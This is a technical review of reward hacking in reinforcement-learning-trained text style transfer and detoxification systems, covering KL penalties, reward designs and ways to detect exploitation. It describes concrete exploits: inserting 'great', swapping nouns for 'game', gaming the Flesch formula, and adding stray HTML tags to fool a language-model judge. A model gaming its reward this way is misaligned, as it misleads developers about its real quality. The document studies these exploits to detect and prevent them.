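A KL penalty reduces the net reward for an exploit but does not rule it out. A larger penalty can also discourage genuine rewrites, because they can be improbable under the reference model too. If the reference model is $e^3$ times more likely to copy the source than to rewrite it, and the rewrite's reward is 0.5 higher than the copy's, the rewrite scores higher after the penalty only when $\beta$ is below 0.167. In this example, a developer has to choose a $\beta$ between 0.033 and 0.167 without knowing either limit.

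The exploit's advantage grows when honest outputs earn nothing. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), which studies image generators, gives the result for a pass-or-fail reward. If a share $q$ of the reference model's outputs pass, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of passing by a constant. With a reward of 1 for a pass, the new share is

$$\frac{e^{1/\beta} q}{1 - q + e^{1/\beta} q}.$$

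Suppose a judge rejects every legitimate rewrite of a difficult sentence but accepts a trick that the reference model writes once in 403 attempts. Even at $\beta = 0.1$, which was safe in the table, the trick's share of the outputs for that sentence rises to 98%.

GRPO also changes the effective weight of the KL penalty, because it divides the rewards by their standard deviation within the group. If the standard deviation is 0.1, a reward difference of 0.2 counts as 2, and the threshold for the exploit in the table rises from 0.033 to about 0.33. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when all the outputs in a group earn the same reward, only the KL term in the objective still affects training.

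The penalty should work best against ungrammatical exploits. An output's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so a stray "great" at the front counts in full however long the sentence is. The perplexity reward of Liu, Neubig and Wieting instead averaged over tokens, which diluted the effect of a stray word in a long sentence. The penalty may be small for replacing "oven" with "game", because the result can be a perfectly normal sentence.

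### Mixed evidence on the penalty

Two studies from 2026 tested KL penalties on policies trained with language models as judges, and got opposite results. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes policies trained on the scores of a judge that doesn't reason before giving its verdict. A stronger judge found similar exploitation with no penalty and with penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1.

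In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small language model scored answers to school mathematics problems, and the model in training learned to get higher scores by adding superfluous brackets and HTML tags. Its scores rose sharply, while its accuracy on the test problems peaked early. A KL penalty prevented most of this, but the paper's proposed method, which penalizes large gradients, gave a better final result.

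The formula may explain the difference. Stray HTML tags in a mathematics answer are very improbable under the reference model, so even a modest $\beta$ penalizes them heavily. If the exploits in the other study were fluent prose, the same values of $\beta$ would have penalized them much less. This remains a guess, because the two experiments also used different tasks, judges and models.

In *Authorship Style Transfer with Policy Optimization*, Liu, Agarwal and May (2024) trained ASTRAPOP to rewrite Reddit posts in the style of another user. The reward combined style scores with a length penalty and had no term for preserving content. They added the length penalty after some early models produced empty or very short outputs. Even so, similarity to the source fell only slightly during this training, from 0.754 to between 0.726 and 0.733, which they attribute to the KL penalty.

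That explanation fits less well for CPO (contrastive preference optimization), one of their three training methods. CPO uses no reference model in its standard form, yet its similarity of 0.726 was almost the same as PPO's 0.729. The earlier fine-tuning, or the limited amount of further training, may have preserved the content without much help from the penalty.

### Three systems and their rewards

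Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, rewrite toxic comments to remove the abuse but keep the point. Gu and colleagues adjust the intensity of a style, such as how positive a review is or how hard a text is to read. Liu, Bahja and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning*, train models to write stories in the style of a famous novelist. This third task is not strictly style transfer, because the model receives a plot rather than a source text to preserve, but it uses a learned style score in the same way.

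| System | Algorithm | Reward | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | GRPO | 5 × probability of non-toxic + similarity to source | Weight not listed |
| Gu and colleagues | PPO | 0.5 × intensity score + 0.3 × typical vocabulary + 0.2 × consistency with source | Initial weight 0.05, adjusted during training |
| Liu, Bahja and colleagues | GRPO | 0.6 × similarity to author + 0.3 × story quality + 0.1 × completeness | Weight 0.0005 |

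### Detoxification

Yu and colleagues used a dataset of about 11,000 toxic comments with human rewrites. They took 20% of the training pairs, discarded those in which the comment and rewrite differed too much in meaning, and fine-tuned on the remaining 2,011. For GRPO, they used all the toxic comments in the training set without their rewrites and sampled four candidates for each. They used a BERT classifier to score non-toxicity and a sentence embedding to score similarity.

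They evaluated the outputs with other models. A classifier trained on a different dataset judged toxicity, and a different embedding measured similarity. The joint score multiplies toxicity, similarity and grammar for each sentence, then averages:

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Non-toxic | Similarity to source | Grammatical | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 58.3 | 52.4 | 99.0 | 30.2 |
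| GRPO without fine-tuning | 78.1 | 70.2 | 96.9 | 52.7 |
| Fine-tuning on all pairs, without GRPO | 86.1 | 83.1 | 93.1 | 65.4 |
| Fine-tuning on filtered pairs, then GRPO | 96.0 | 82.4 | 88.4 | 69.6 |

GRPO raised the share of non-toxic outputs by about 10 points over ordinary fine-tuning and hardly changed the similarity. It also did better on comments from two other datasets. Fine-tuning beforehand was essential. Without it, the model refused to rewrite 99 of the 671 test comments even after GRPO, down from 278 with the prompt alone. (The similarity and grammar figures in the first two rows leave out the refusals.)

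Fewer outputs were grammatical after GRPO. Yu and colleagues describe this as a slight loss of fluency in exchange for preserving meaning. That is plausible, because a rewrite that stays close to a carelessly written comment keeps its grammatical errors. They credit clipping and the KL penalty with limiting the loss of fluency, but their ablations did not include a run without the penalty.

The paper identifies no exploit. The closest result comes from a test of the reward's weight on non-toxicity. Raising the weight from 1 to 5 increased the share of non-toxic outputs from 92.9% to 96.0%, but at 7 the share fell to 95.2%. The paper suggests that a larger weight cannot help because the classifier in the reward is too lenient and misses subtle toxicity that the evaluation classifier detects. The drop amounts to five comments out of 671, too few to establish that explanation.

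The reward allows two exploits. One is to write a non-toxic sentence that drops the original content. A weighted sum can rank such a sentence above a faithful rewrite when non-toxicity counts five times as much as similarity. The average similarity was 82.4, measured with an embedding that was not part of the reward, which is good evidence that the model did not do this often.

The generator could also delete the swear words and leave the insult. The output would be fluent and close to its source, so the similarity reward and the KL penalty would not do much to prevent it, and a classifier that relies on offensive vocabulary would accept it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their system handles implicit toxicity poorly, mainly, they believe, because the training data lacks examples. Their separate evaluation classifier can catch some of these cases, but it may share this weakness, and they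 use only automatic measures.

### Intensity control

Gu and colleagues used a much smaller model, Flan-T5-large, with 783 million parameters. The intensity score in their reward comes from the style classifier for sentiment. For readability, it comes from a formula, the Flesch Reading Ease score:

$$\text{FRE} = 206.835 - 1.015 \cdot \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \cdot \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}.$$

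Higher scores mean easier text, and the reward is greatest when the output's score equals the target. The vocabulary reward is high when the output's TF-IDF values match those of the target level better than those of the other levels.

Their KL penalty has an initial weight of 0.05 and a target of 6. In such schemes, the weight rises when the measured divergence is above the target and falls when it is below. If the generator always wrote one output that the fine-tuned reference model produces with probability $e^{-6}$, or about once in 403 attempts, its divergence would be exactly 6. The generator could therefore meet the target while always writing an output that the reference model rarely produces.

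All the PPO versions in the following table also have the consistency reward. The distances are in Flesch points for readability and in stars for sentiment. The overlap is the longest common subsequence as a percentage of the output's length.

| Training | Readability: distance from target | Readability: overlap with source | Sentiment: distance from target | Sentiment: overlap with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
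| Fine-tuning only | 8.81 | 60.5 | 0.223 | 45.2 |
| PPO with intensity score | 6.39 | 59.0 | 0.219 | 48.2 |
| PPO with vocabulary reward | 5.55 | 57.0 | 0.220 | 48.0 |
| PPO with both | 5.86 | 58.3 | 0.219 | 47.8 |

Reinforcement learning improved readability control but made almost no difference to sentiment control. The full system's overall sentiment figure of 0.219 may also be wrong. For "very positive" reviews, the published table gives an average rating of 4.9374 and a distance of 0.0374 from five stars, but a rating of 4.9374 is 0.0626 from five stars. If the rating is correct, the overall figure is 0.224, no better than fine-tuning alone.

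The distance also understates errors, because it compares the average rating with the target, so errors in opposite directions cancel. When the request was for positive text, the classifier labelled 1,916 outputs as very positive, yet the average rating for all outputs at the requested level was only 0.15 stars too high.

Gu and colleagues report no exploits, but their main metric is the equally weighted sum of the intensity and vocabulary rewards, so an output that exploited either one would count as an improvement. The Flesch score provides an independent check on the version trained with only the vocabulary reward, which never received that score during PPO and still came closest to the target readability. Its gain is therefore more than a better fit to its own reward, although the Flesch score had already helped to select the fine-tuning data.

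The Flesch formula is easy to exploit. Inserting a full stop in the middle of a 20-word sentence raises the score by about 10 points, half the width of the middle-school level, whether or not the two fragments make sense. Adding a syllable to a 20-word text lowers the score by about 4 points. In one example, a college-level rewrite turns advice to order "the pitcher of beer" into an imperative "to reserve a pitcher of lager". The longer words suit the target level but slightly change the advice.

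Another weakness is that neither the consistency reward nor the overlap measure, which divides by the output's length, penalizes omissions. A shorter output could therefore raise both. Content was not the focus of Gu and colleagues' work, so they gave the consistency reward the smallest weight and did not test the system without it.

### Stories in the style of an author

Liu, Bahja and colleagues trained a separate 8-billion-parameter model for each of four novelists: Jane Austen, Mark Twain, Thomas Hardy and Charles Dickens. The style reward compares each generated story with a passage from one of the novelist's books, using a sentence embedding that they fine-tuned on 100,000 pairs of text to recognize whether two passages have the same author. A language model rates the story's quality from 1 to 9, and the completeness reward requires an appropriate length and the closing words "THE END".

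They tried five values of $\beta$ on the Twain model. At 0.002 and above, reward improved little and training often deteriorated partway through. The value they chose, 0.0005, did slightly better than no penalty. Divergence from the reference model grew rapidly at the higher values, although at the optimum a stronger penalty never increases it. Those runs were evidently unstable, and the formula for $p^*$ is of little use for predicting a run that never gets near the optimum.

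With a coefficient of 0.0005, the penalty is very weak. If a story that exploits the reward is $e^6$ times less likely under the reference model than one that does not, the penalty lowers its reward by only 0.003 more. Raising the similarity score by 0.1 adds 0.06 to the total reward, enough to offset the penalty on a story $e^{120}$ times less likely under the reference model. The sweep also cannot show whether the penalty curbs exploitation, because the settings were compared by reward, which a successful exploit raises.

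The trained models scored far higher than GPT-oss-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI that they only prompted:

| Author | Trained model | GPT-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Jane Austen | 0.984 | 0.521 |
| Mark Twain | 0.962 | 0.663 |
| Thomas Hardy | 0.819 | 0.511 |
| Charles Dickens | 0.807 | 0.370 |

These scores come from the same embedding that supplied the reward. They are rescaled and capped at 1, which represents the similarity that only a quarter of genuine same-author pairs exceed. An average of 0.984 means that nearly all the Austen stories were close to this level or above it. By this measure, they resemble Austen more than most of her own passages resemble one another, which suggests that the model may have learned to exaggerate the features that raise the score.

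Liu, Bahja and colleagues acknowledge that the embedding may respond partly to vocabulary and subject matter. They chose it from four candidates partly because it seldom gave high scores to passages by different authors, since they thought such scores could be exploited. They also warn that training on only 50 plots can encourage repeated structures that earn a high reward, such as similar openings, but they do not measure how often this repetition occurs.

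Comparing every story with a single book can lead the model to copy that book's names, settings and recurring phrases. A story could then resemble *Pride and Prejudice* without having Austen's narrative voice. As a check, the Austen and Hardy test books were kept out of the embedding's training data. This shows that the embedding works on unfamiliar books, but not that it works on stories from a generator trained to score well on it. A second style measure or human readers would have tested that, but the results tables include neither.

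### Restricting the weights instead

A developer can also limit how much the generator changes by training very few parameters. *AuthorMix* (Thillainathan, Lee et al., 2026) trains small add-on sets of weights, called adapters, each of which makes Llama-3.1-8B write like a particular author. To imitate a new author, it combines four adapters and uses GRPO to learn how strongly each one acts at each of the model's 32 layers. Only these 128 numbers change, and there is no KL penalty. The reward is the geometric mean of an embedding-based style score and a score for mutual implication between source and output.

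ASTRAPOP was trained with the same reward and algorithm as AuthorMix, but its training could change all the weights of a single adapter. Both systems moved about equally far towards the target style (0.17 for ASTRAPOP and 0.16 for AuthorMix), but mutual implication was 0.62 for ASTRAPOP and 0.83 for AuthorMix. The restriction on what training could change in AuthorMix may explain part of this gap. Another part probably comes from ASTRAPOP's first step, which paraphrases the source into neutral English and can lose content before the generator begins.

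Thillainathan and colleagues also trained AuthorMix on each half of the reward separately, for two target authors. With only the meaning reward, it almost copied its input. With only the style reward, its style score was 0.11, lower than the 0.15 it reached with both. They attribute the lower score to degenerate rewrites. But a generator that exploited the style score would have raised it, so this run looks more like a failure to optimize the reward than an exploit.

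The main comparison used a style embedding and a measure of meaning that were not used in training. AuthorMix still had the best combined score, 0.50 against 0.45 for the next best systems. In a separate test, people who saw passages by the source and target authors matched its rewrites to the target author 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Their choices did not correlate significantly with the style score used in the reward. But they agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance, so the lack of a significant correlation may reflect the difficulty of the judgement as much as a flaw in the score.

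## Detecting exploitation in evaluation

A rising style reward doesn't show whether the generator is learning the task or learning to exploit the classifier, so researchers evaluate the finished outputs with separate measures. For style, they usually use a second classifier trained on the same two collections of sentences as the reward classifier.

### Classifiers with the same false cues

In the Amazon experiments of Liu and colleagues, the reward classifier, fastText and BERT all learned sentiment from reviews in which "game" appears mostly in complaints. The last two evaluated the outputs:

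| Amazon sentences | Accuracy according to fastText | Accuracy according to BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 43.0 | 51.3 |
| Final system | 62.2 | 57.6 |
| Version that swapped nouns for "game" or "phone" | 83.2 | 70.4 |

Both evaluation classifiers ranked the exploiting version first and the human rewrites last. The exploiting version led the human rewrites by 40 points with fastText and 19 with BERT, and it led the final system by 21 points with fastText and 13 with BERT. Its leads were smaller with BERT, the stronger classifier, but a developer who looked only at BERT's scores would still have picked the wrong system.

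Training the evaluation classifier on other data can help with some cues but not others. A classifier that learned sentiment from film reviews would be unlikely to treat "game" as negative. It would probably still label a complaint as positive if "great" were added to the front, because "great" signals praise in almost any collection of reviews. It would also make more mistakes on ordinary product reviews, since people use different words to complain about films and phones.

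### Human rewrites as a yardstick

Sentences that people wrote for the same task give a rough idea of how high an honest score can go. Liu and colleagues ran fastText on the human rewrites and on unchanged copies of the source sentences as well as on the systems' outputs:

| Dataset | Unchanged copies | Human rewrites | Final system | Earlier systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (sentiment) | 4.1 | 70.7 | 94.2 | 86.0 to 89.0 |
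| Amazon (sentiment) | 21.1 | 43.0 | 62.2 | 50.0 to 79.9 |
| GYAFC (formality) | 15.8 | 84.5 | 71.8 | 51.2 to 62.0 |

On Yelp, the final system scored almost 24 points higher than the human rewrites, even after the repair that largely stopped it from inserting sentiment words at the front. This gap is a reason to look more closely, but it does not prove exploitation. All five earlier systems also beat the human rewrites by at least 15 points, including Li and colleagues' system, which was never trained against a style classifier.

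Genuine human rewrites can score low, partly because people can change the sentiment without using strong words. For example, a person might rewrite a complaint that the soup was cold to say that it arrived steaming, which is praise without an obviously positive word. A generator trained on hundreds of thousands of reviews will instead tend towards the most typical wording of the target collection, which a classifier trained on that collection recognizes best.

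Some of the human rewrites are also bad. Li and colleagues' raters accepted 75% of the Yelp rewrites and 44% of the Amazon ones, close to the 70.7 and 43.0 in the table. The raters applied a broader standard than the classifier, so the match may be a coincidence, but it fits the idea that many Amazon rewrites did not clearly change the sentiment.

Choosing between these explanations would require people to rate human rewrites and system outputs side by side without knowing which is which. Liu and colleagues collected ratings only for the systems, but those ratings suggest that accuracy differences in this range mean little. On Yelp, raters gave the final system and B-GST the same style score, 2.42 out of 3, although the final system's accuracy under fastText was 8 points higher.

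A system that scores below humans may still be exploiting the classifier, because a generator can exploit it on some sentences and fail on many others. The final system's score on GYAFC, about 13 points below the human score, therefore does not rule out exploitation.

In detoxification, human rewrites lost to several systems for a different reason, as the scores of Yu and colleagues show:

| Rewrites of toxic comments | Non-toxic | Similarity to source | Grammatical | Joint score |
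|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 95.5 | 77.3 | 88.2 | 65.4 |
| BART, fine-tuned on human rewrites | 87.2 | 86.7 | 89.1 | 66.4 |
| ParaDetox, an earlier system fine-tuned on human rewrites | 90.3 | 85.8 | 89.0 | 67.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with fine-tuning and GRPO | 96.0 | 82.4 | 88.4 | 69.6 |

Human rewrites removed toxicity about as well as the best system did but scored lower on similarity. BART was trained only to imitate human rewrites, so it cannot have exploited a reward, yet its joint score was higher than theirs. It left more toxicity in place than people did, but its higher similarity outweighed this. The joint score therefore favours smaller edits than people think necessary.

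Yu and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms human annotators on all four measures, and suggest that it could replace them in building datasets. The BART result and their test on a Hugging Face dataset are both reasons for caution about replacing annotators. In that test, the reference rewrites had a joint score of only 40.0 because the classifier labelled just 60.2% of them non-toxic. Yu and colleagues describe the dataset's annotation as relatively poor, so outscoring its references is weak evidence of a system's quality.

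In *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025) include a human rewrite in the style score. They argue that a toxicity classifier alone does not account for how toxic the source was or how well a person rewrote it. An output scores 0 if the classifier rates it more toxic than the source. It scores 1 if the classifier rates it at least as neutral as the human rewrite, and making it more neutral than that cannot raise the score.

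Capping the score at the classifier's probability for the human rewrite does not stop an exploit from earning the maximum score, since the exploit only has to match that probability. The cap is also too low when the classifier underrates the human rewrite. If the classifier gives a subtle but good human rewrite a 0.2 probability of being neutral, any output with a probability of at least 0.2 earns the maximum score.

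### Useless systems that score well

Researchers can also test the measures by scoring trivial systems. Krishna and colleagues built one that mixed copied inputs with random target-style sentences. It beat two real formality systems on averaged scores, but not when the scores were combined sentence by sentence.

The published numbers allow a reconstruction of how this happens. The mixture, which copied its input 40% of the time, had an average accuracy of 58.9% and an average similarity of 38.9. A system that always copies scored 5.2 and 80.1. The random sentences must therefore have scored about 95 for accuracy and 11 for similarity. Multiplying the two averages gives

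$$0.589 \times 0.389 = 0.23,$$

whereas averaging the products gives

$$0.4 \times 0.052 \times 0.801 + 0.6 \times 0.95 \times 0.11 = 0.08.$$

With the fluency score of 0.89, the second figure becomes 0.07, close to the published 7.3 out of 100. In general, for accuracy $A$ and similarity $S$,

$$\mathbb{E}[A S] = \mathbb{E}[A]\,\mathbb{E}[S] + \text{Cov}(A, S),$$

and the covariance is strongly negative for this system, because the sentences that pass on style are the ones that fail on content. The product of the averages leaves that term out. The joint score that Krishna and colleagues propose includes it:

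$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\, S_i\, F_i,$$

where $A_i$ and the fluency score $F_i$ are each 0 or 1. Only 3 of the 23 papers in their survey combined scores sentence by sentence when they reported absolute performance.

The fluency term $F_i$ comes from a classifier of grammatical acceptability instead of perplexity. The classifier is better suited to detecting the inserted-word exploit, because inserting a word barely raises perplexity. If the classifier rejects a sentence, that sentence's joint score is zero.

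Pang and Gimpel kept perplexity in their combined score but penalized values below 30 as well as high ones, because they had noticed that text with abnormally low perplexity typically consists of words and phrases that do not form a meaningful sentence. The fluency factor in their score is 67 at a perplexity of 30. It falls to 0 as perplexity rises to 97, but only to 38 as perplexity drops to 1, the lowest possible value. Because the combined score takes a cube root, the penalty for low perplexity reduces it by at most 17%.

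This weak penalty probably reflects the outputs the annotators compared. The model versions used for validation had average perplexities between 22 and 63, so few sentences can have been extremely predictable. A developer who expects a generator to produce repetitive stock phrases would need a stricter lower limit.

Even a sentence-level score can reward a useless change. In *Style Transfer for Texts*, Tikhonov, Shibaev and colleagues (2019) took the outputs of Yelp systems and replaced each one that a style classifier rejected. The replacement was a copy of an accepted output from the same batch, chosen for the highest BLEU against the source. Accuracy rose to 100%, BLEU against the sources stayed within the normal variation between training runs, and BLEU against the human rewrites increased.

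The joint score $J$ would not have caught this either. A rejected output contributes 0 to $J$, so replacing it with a duplicate that passes on style and has any similarity to the source raises the score. Counting repeated outputs would expose the manipulation.

Tikhonov and colleagues retrained several systems from scratch five times each. Between runs of the same system, accuracy varied by up to 5 points and BLEU by up to 8, and the error margins of different systems overlapped. A difference of only a few points between single runs therefore cannot show that a repair works. In Liu and colleagues' first-word deletion test, the exploiting and repaired Yelp systems differed by about 30 points, far more than the variation between runs.

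### Agreement between the measures and people

A measure is more useful for finding exploitation if its scores for individual sentences agree with human ratings. Published agreement varies a great deal. Briakou, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Evaluation Metrics for Style Transfer*, tested measures of formality transfer in four languages. Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, did so for sentiment transfer and detoxification. The following rank correlations are for English, with 1 meaning perfect agreement on the order of the outputs:

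| Study | Task | Content measure | Fluency measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and Gimpel | Sentiment | 0.79 (embedding similarity) | 0.81 (perplexity) |
| Briakou and colleagues | Formality | 0.49 (embedding similarity) | 0.40 (perplexity) |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Sentiment | 0.27 (embedding similarity) | 0.13 (perplexity) |

The studies used different embeddings, language models and instructions to raters, so the decline is only suggestive. One likely cause is that the systems improved. Early systems' outputs ranged from good sentences to nonsense, which almost any measure can separate. Most of the outputs in the 2025 study came from large language models, which seldom write nonsense, so the raters and the measures had only small differences to agree on.

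High agreement on ordinary outputs is weak evidence that a measure will be reliable on outputs from a generator trained on it. The correlation of 0.79 comes from systems whose training did not reward raising embedding similarity in unusual ways.

Briakou and colleagues tested the binary classifiers usually used to evaluate style. Their best one had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances false positives and false negatives) of 90 on human-written English sentences. On system outputs, it did worse the closer a sentence was to neutral formality, and most outputs were close to neutral. The researchers warn that testing a classifier only on human rewrites is unrealistic and can mislead.

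Their review of earlier papers supports the same conclusion. By their count, the style classifier and the human raters ranked different systems first 59% of the time, although the review lists only about ten such comparisons. They recommend a model that predicts how formal a text is, whose predictions had a rank correlation of 0.67 with human ratings in English.

A measure can rank systems fairly well and still be useless for finding individual outputs that exploit the classifier. At the sentence level, BLEU against human rewrites had the weakest agreement with human judgments of content of all the measures tested, 0.31 in English and 0.00 in Italian. But it correctly identified which of two systems was better overall in 30 of 40 comparisons, more often than any other measure. Averaging over many sentences cancels random errors, but not errors that raise the score every time, such as those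 caused by swapping in "game" to make a review look negative.

A metric can also work for one purpose and fail for another. In the formality study, chrF, which counts matching character sequences, was the best measure of content preservation when it compared outputs with their sources. In detoxification, evaluators had used it to measure fluency by comparing outputs with human rewrites, but Protasov and colleagues found that its correlation with fluency ratings was close to zero in English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Ukrainian.

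### Language models as judges

A researcher can also prompt a large language model to grade the outputs. The model learned sentiment from more than the two style collections, so it is less likely to treat "game" as negative. It can also compare each output with its source, which a style classifier cannot do.

Mukherjee and colleagues compared two judges, OpenAI's GPT-4 and the much smaller Llama-3.1 8B, with older measures. The table gives Pearson correlations with human ratings for English outputs:

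| Task and quality | Older measure | GPT-4 | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: style | 0.51 (classifier) | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Sentiment: content | 0.54 (embedding similarity) | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment: fluency | 0.13 (perplexity) | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Detoxification: style | 0.36 (classifier) | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| Detoxification: content | 0.28 (embedding similarity) | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Detoxification: fluency | 0.06 (perplexity) | 0.16 | 0.16 |

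GPT-4's style ratings agreed with human ratings far more closely than the classifier's did. This is the most useful result for detecting exploitation, since a judge that reads the whole sentence should recognize "great the waiter was rude" as a complaint. GPT-4's content ratings were less reliable, perhaps partly because the task leaves room for reasonable disagreement about whether a reversed opinion counts as lost content.

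The small model was a poor judge, and its style grades for sentiment in Hindi and Bengali even had a slightly negative correlation with human ratings. Asking it whether the style had changed, rather than for a grade on a scale, raised the English sentiment correlation from 0.16 to 0.49. Both judges are old by late-2026 standards, so the figures mainly show how much agreement with human ratings depends on the choice of model and prompt.

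Later studies mostly concern a related task, writing in the style of a particular person. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025) reports an accuracy of 0.815 for GPT-4.1 as a judge, 0.733 for BLEU and 0.722 for the best style embedding. Nearly all the measures were least accurate on text from language models, which is the text that matters for exploitation. Compared with the easiest setting, accuracy on this text fell by 38.3% for style embeddings, 26.7% for word-overlap measures and 11.3% for language-model judges.

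*Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.864 between a judge's style scores and human ones. The correlation is between average scores for five models writing in four styles, so, as with BLEU, it supports using the judge to rank systems but not to pick out bad sentences.

Judges are more likely to notice that a strongly styled output has changed the facts if they grade style and factual accuracy separately. In *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (2026), which covers ten languages, judges see both the style example and the content source, and they give separate grades for style, factual accuracy, usability and leakage from the style example.

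Language models used as judges also have biases. The 2023 study of chatbot answers by Zheng and colleagues, which made the method popular, found that judges tend to favour longer answers and may change their verdict when two answers swap places. *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025) cites an evaluation of 11 models that found agreement with people varied widely between datasets and concluded that such models were not ready to replace human judges. Providers also update commercial models, so a later run may not reproduce the same grades.

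A common precaution is to use several judges. *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026) uses two judges from different model families to reduce the bias of any one model. *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (2026), which evaluates descriptions of how a person speaks, uses three, and every pair of judges ranked the systems in nearly the same order. Such agreement shows that the ranking does not depend on a single judge, but all the judges could still make the same error, as fastText and BERT did on Amazon.

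As a more direct test, the captioning benchmark's developers damaged correct captions in controlled ways and confirmed that the judges' scores changed in response. They also asked 13 listeners to choose between captions for 100 pairs.

A judge is independent only as long as it is not used in training. A generator can learn to exploit a language model's grades just as it exploits a classifier's, as the stray HTML tags in answers to school mathematics problems showed. Model selection carries a milder form of the same risk. Pang and Gimpel note that measures that need no human references are convenient for tuning and for choosing between saved models. But picking the best of many saved models by one measure favours those that happen to exploit it, so at least one measure should be kept unused until the final evaluation.

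### A practical set of checks

The planted-fault test is easy to adapt to sentiment. A developer can put "great" in front of a few hundred known complaints, or replace a noun in each with "game", and run every evaluation measure on the results. A measure that scores these sentences as positive will also do so when a generator produces them. The test takes minutes and needs no trained generator.

Reading a random sample of outputs is the most general check, because it can reveal a trick that nobody thought to test for. If a share $q$ of the outputs contain the trick, the probability that a sample of $n$ includes at least one is

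$$1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

If a trick appears in 5% of outputs, a sample of 60 sentences has a 95% chance of including it at least once. One example may not look like a pattern, so it helps to count words in the outputs as well. For instance, Tikhonov and colleagues report an output that changes "good drinks, and good company" to "9:30 drinks, and 9:30 company". Counting how often "9:30" appears would show whether it is a one-off error or a word that the system uses whenever it produces a negative sentence.

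| Check | What it catches | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Run the measures on sentences with planted faults | Measures that a known trick can fool | Tricks that nobody has planted |
| Score unchanged copies and random target-style sentences | Measures that a useless system can satisfy | Small edits that fool the classifier |
| Score human rewrites | Accuracy well beyond what people achieve | Exploits that score below the human level |
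| Use a classifier trained on other data | Cues specific to one dataset, such as "game" | Cues found everywhere, such as "great" |
| Compare word counts in outputs, sources and human rewrites | Noun swaps and stock phrases | Exploits with varied wording |
| Count repeated outputs | One answer given to many inputs | Varied outputs with the wrong content |
| Delete the first word and score again | Sentiment words inserted at the front | Insertions elsewhere in the sentence |
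| Multiply the scores for each sentence before averaging | Systems that alternate between copying the input and ignoring it | Outputs that pass every measure |
| Retrain several times | Improvements that are only chance | Exploits that appear in every run |
| Ask a language-model judge that sees the source | Complaints with stray praise, and missing content | Errors that the judge shares with the reward |
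| Have people rate outputs and human rewrites without knowing which is which | Unforeseen tricks, and classifiers that underrate human wording | Rare errors, and shades of formality that raters cannot distinguish |
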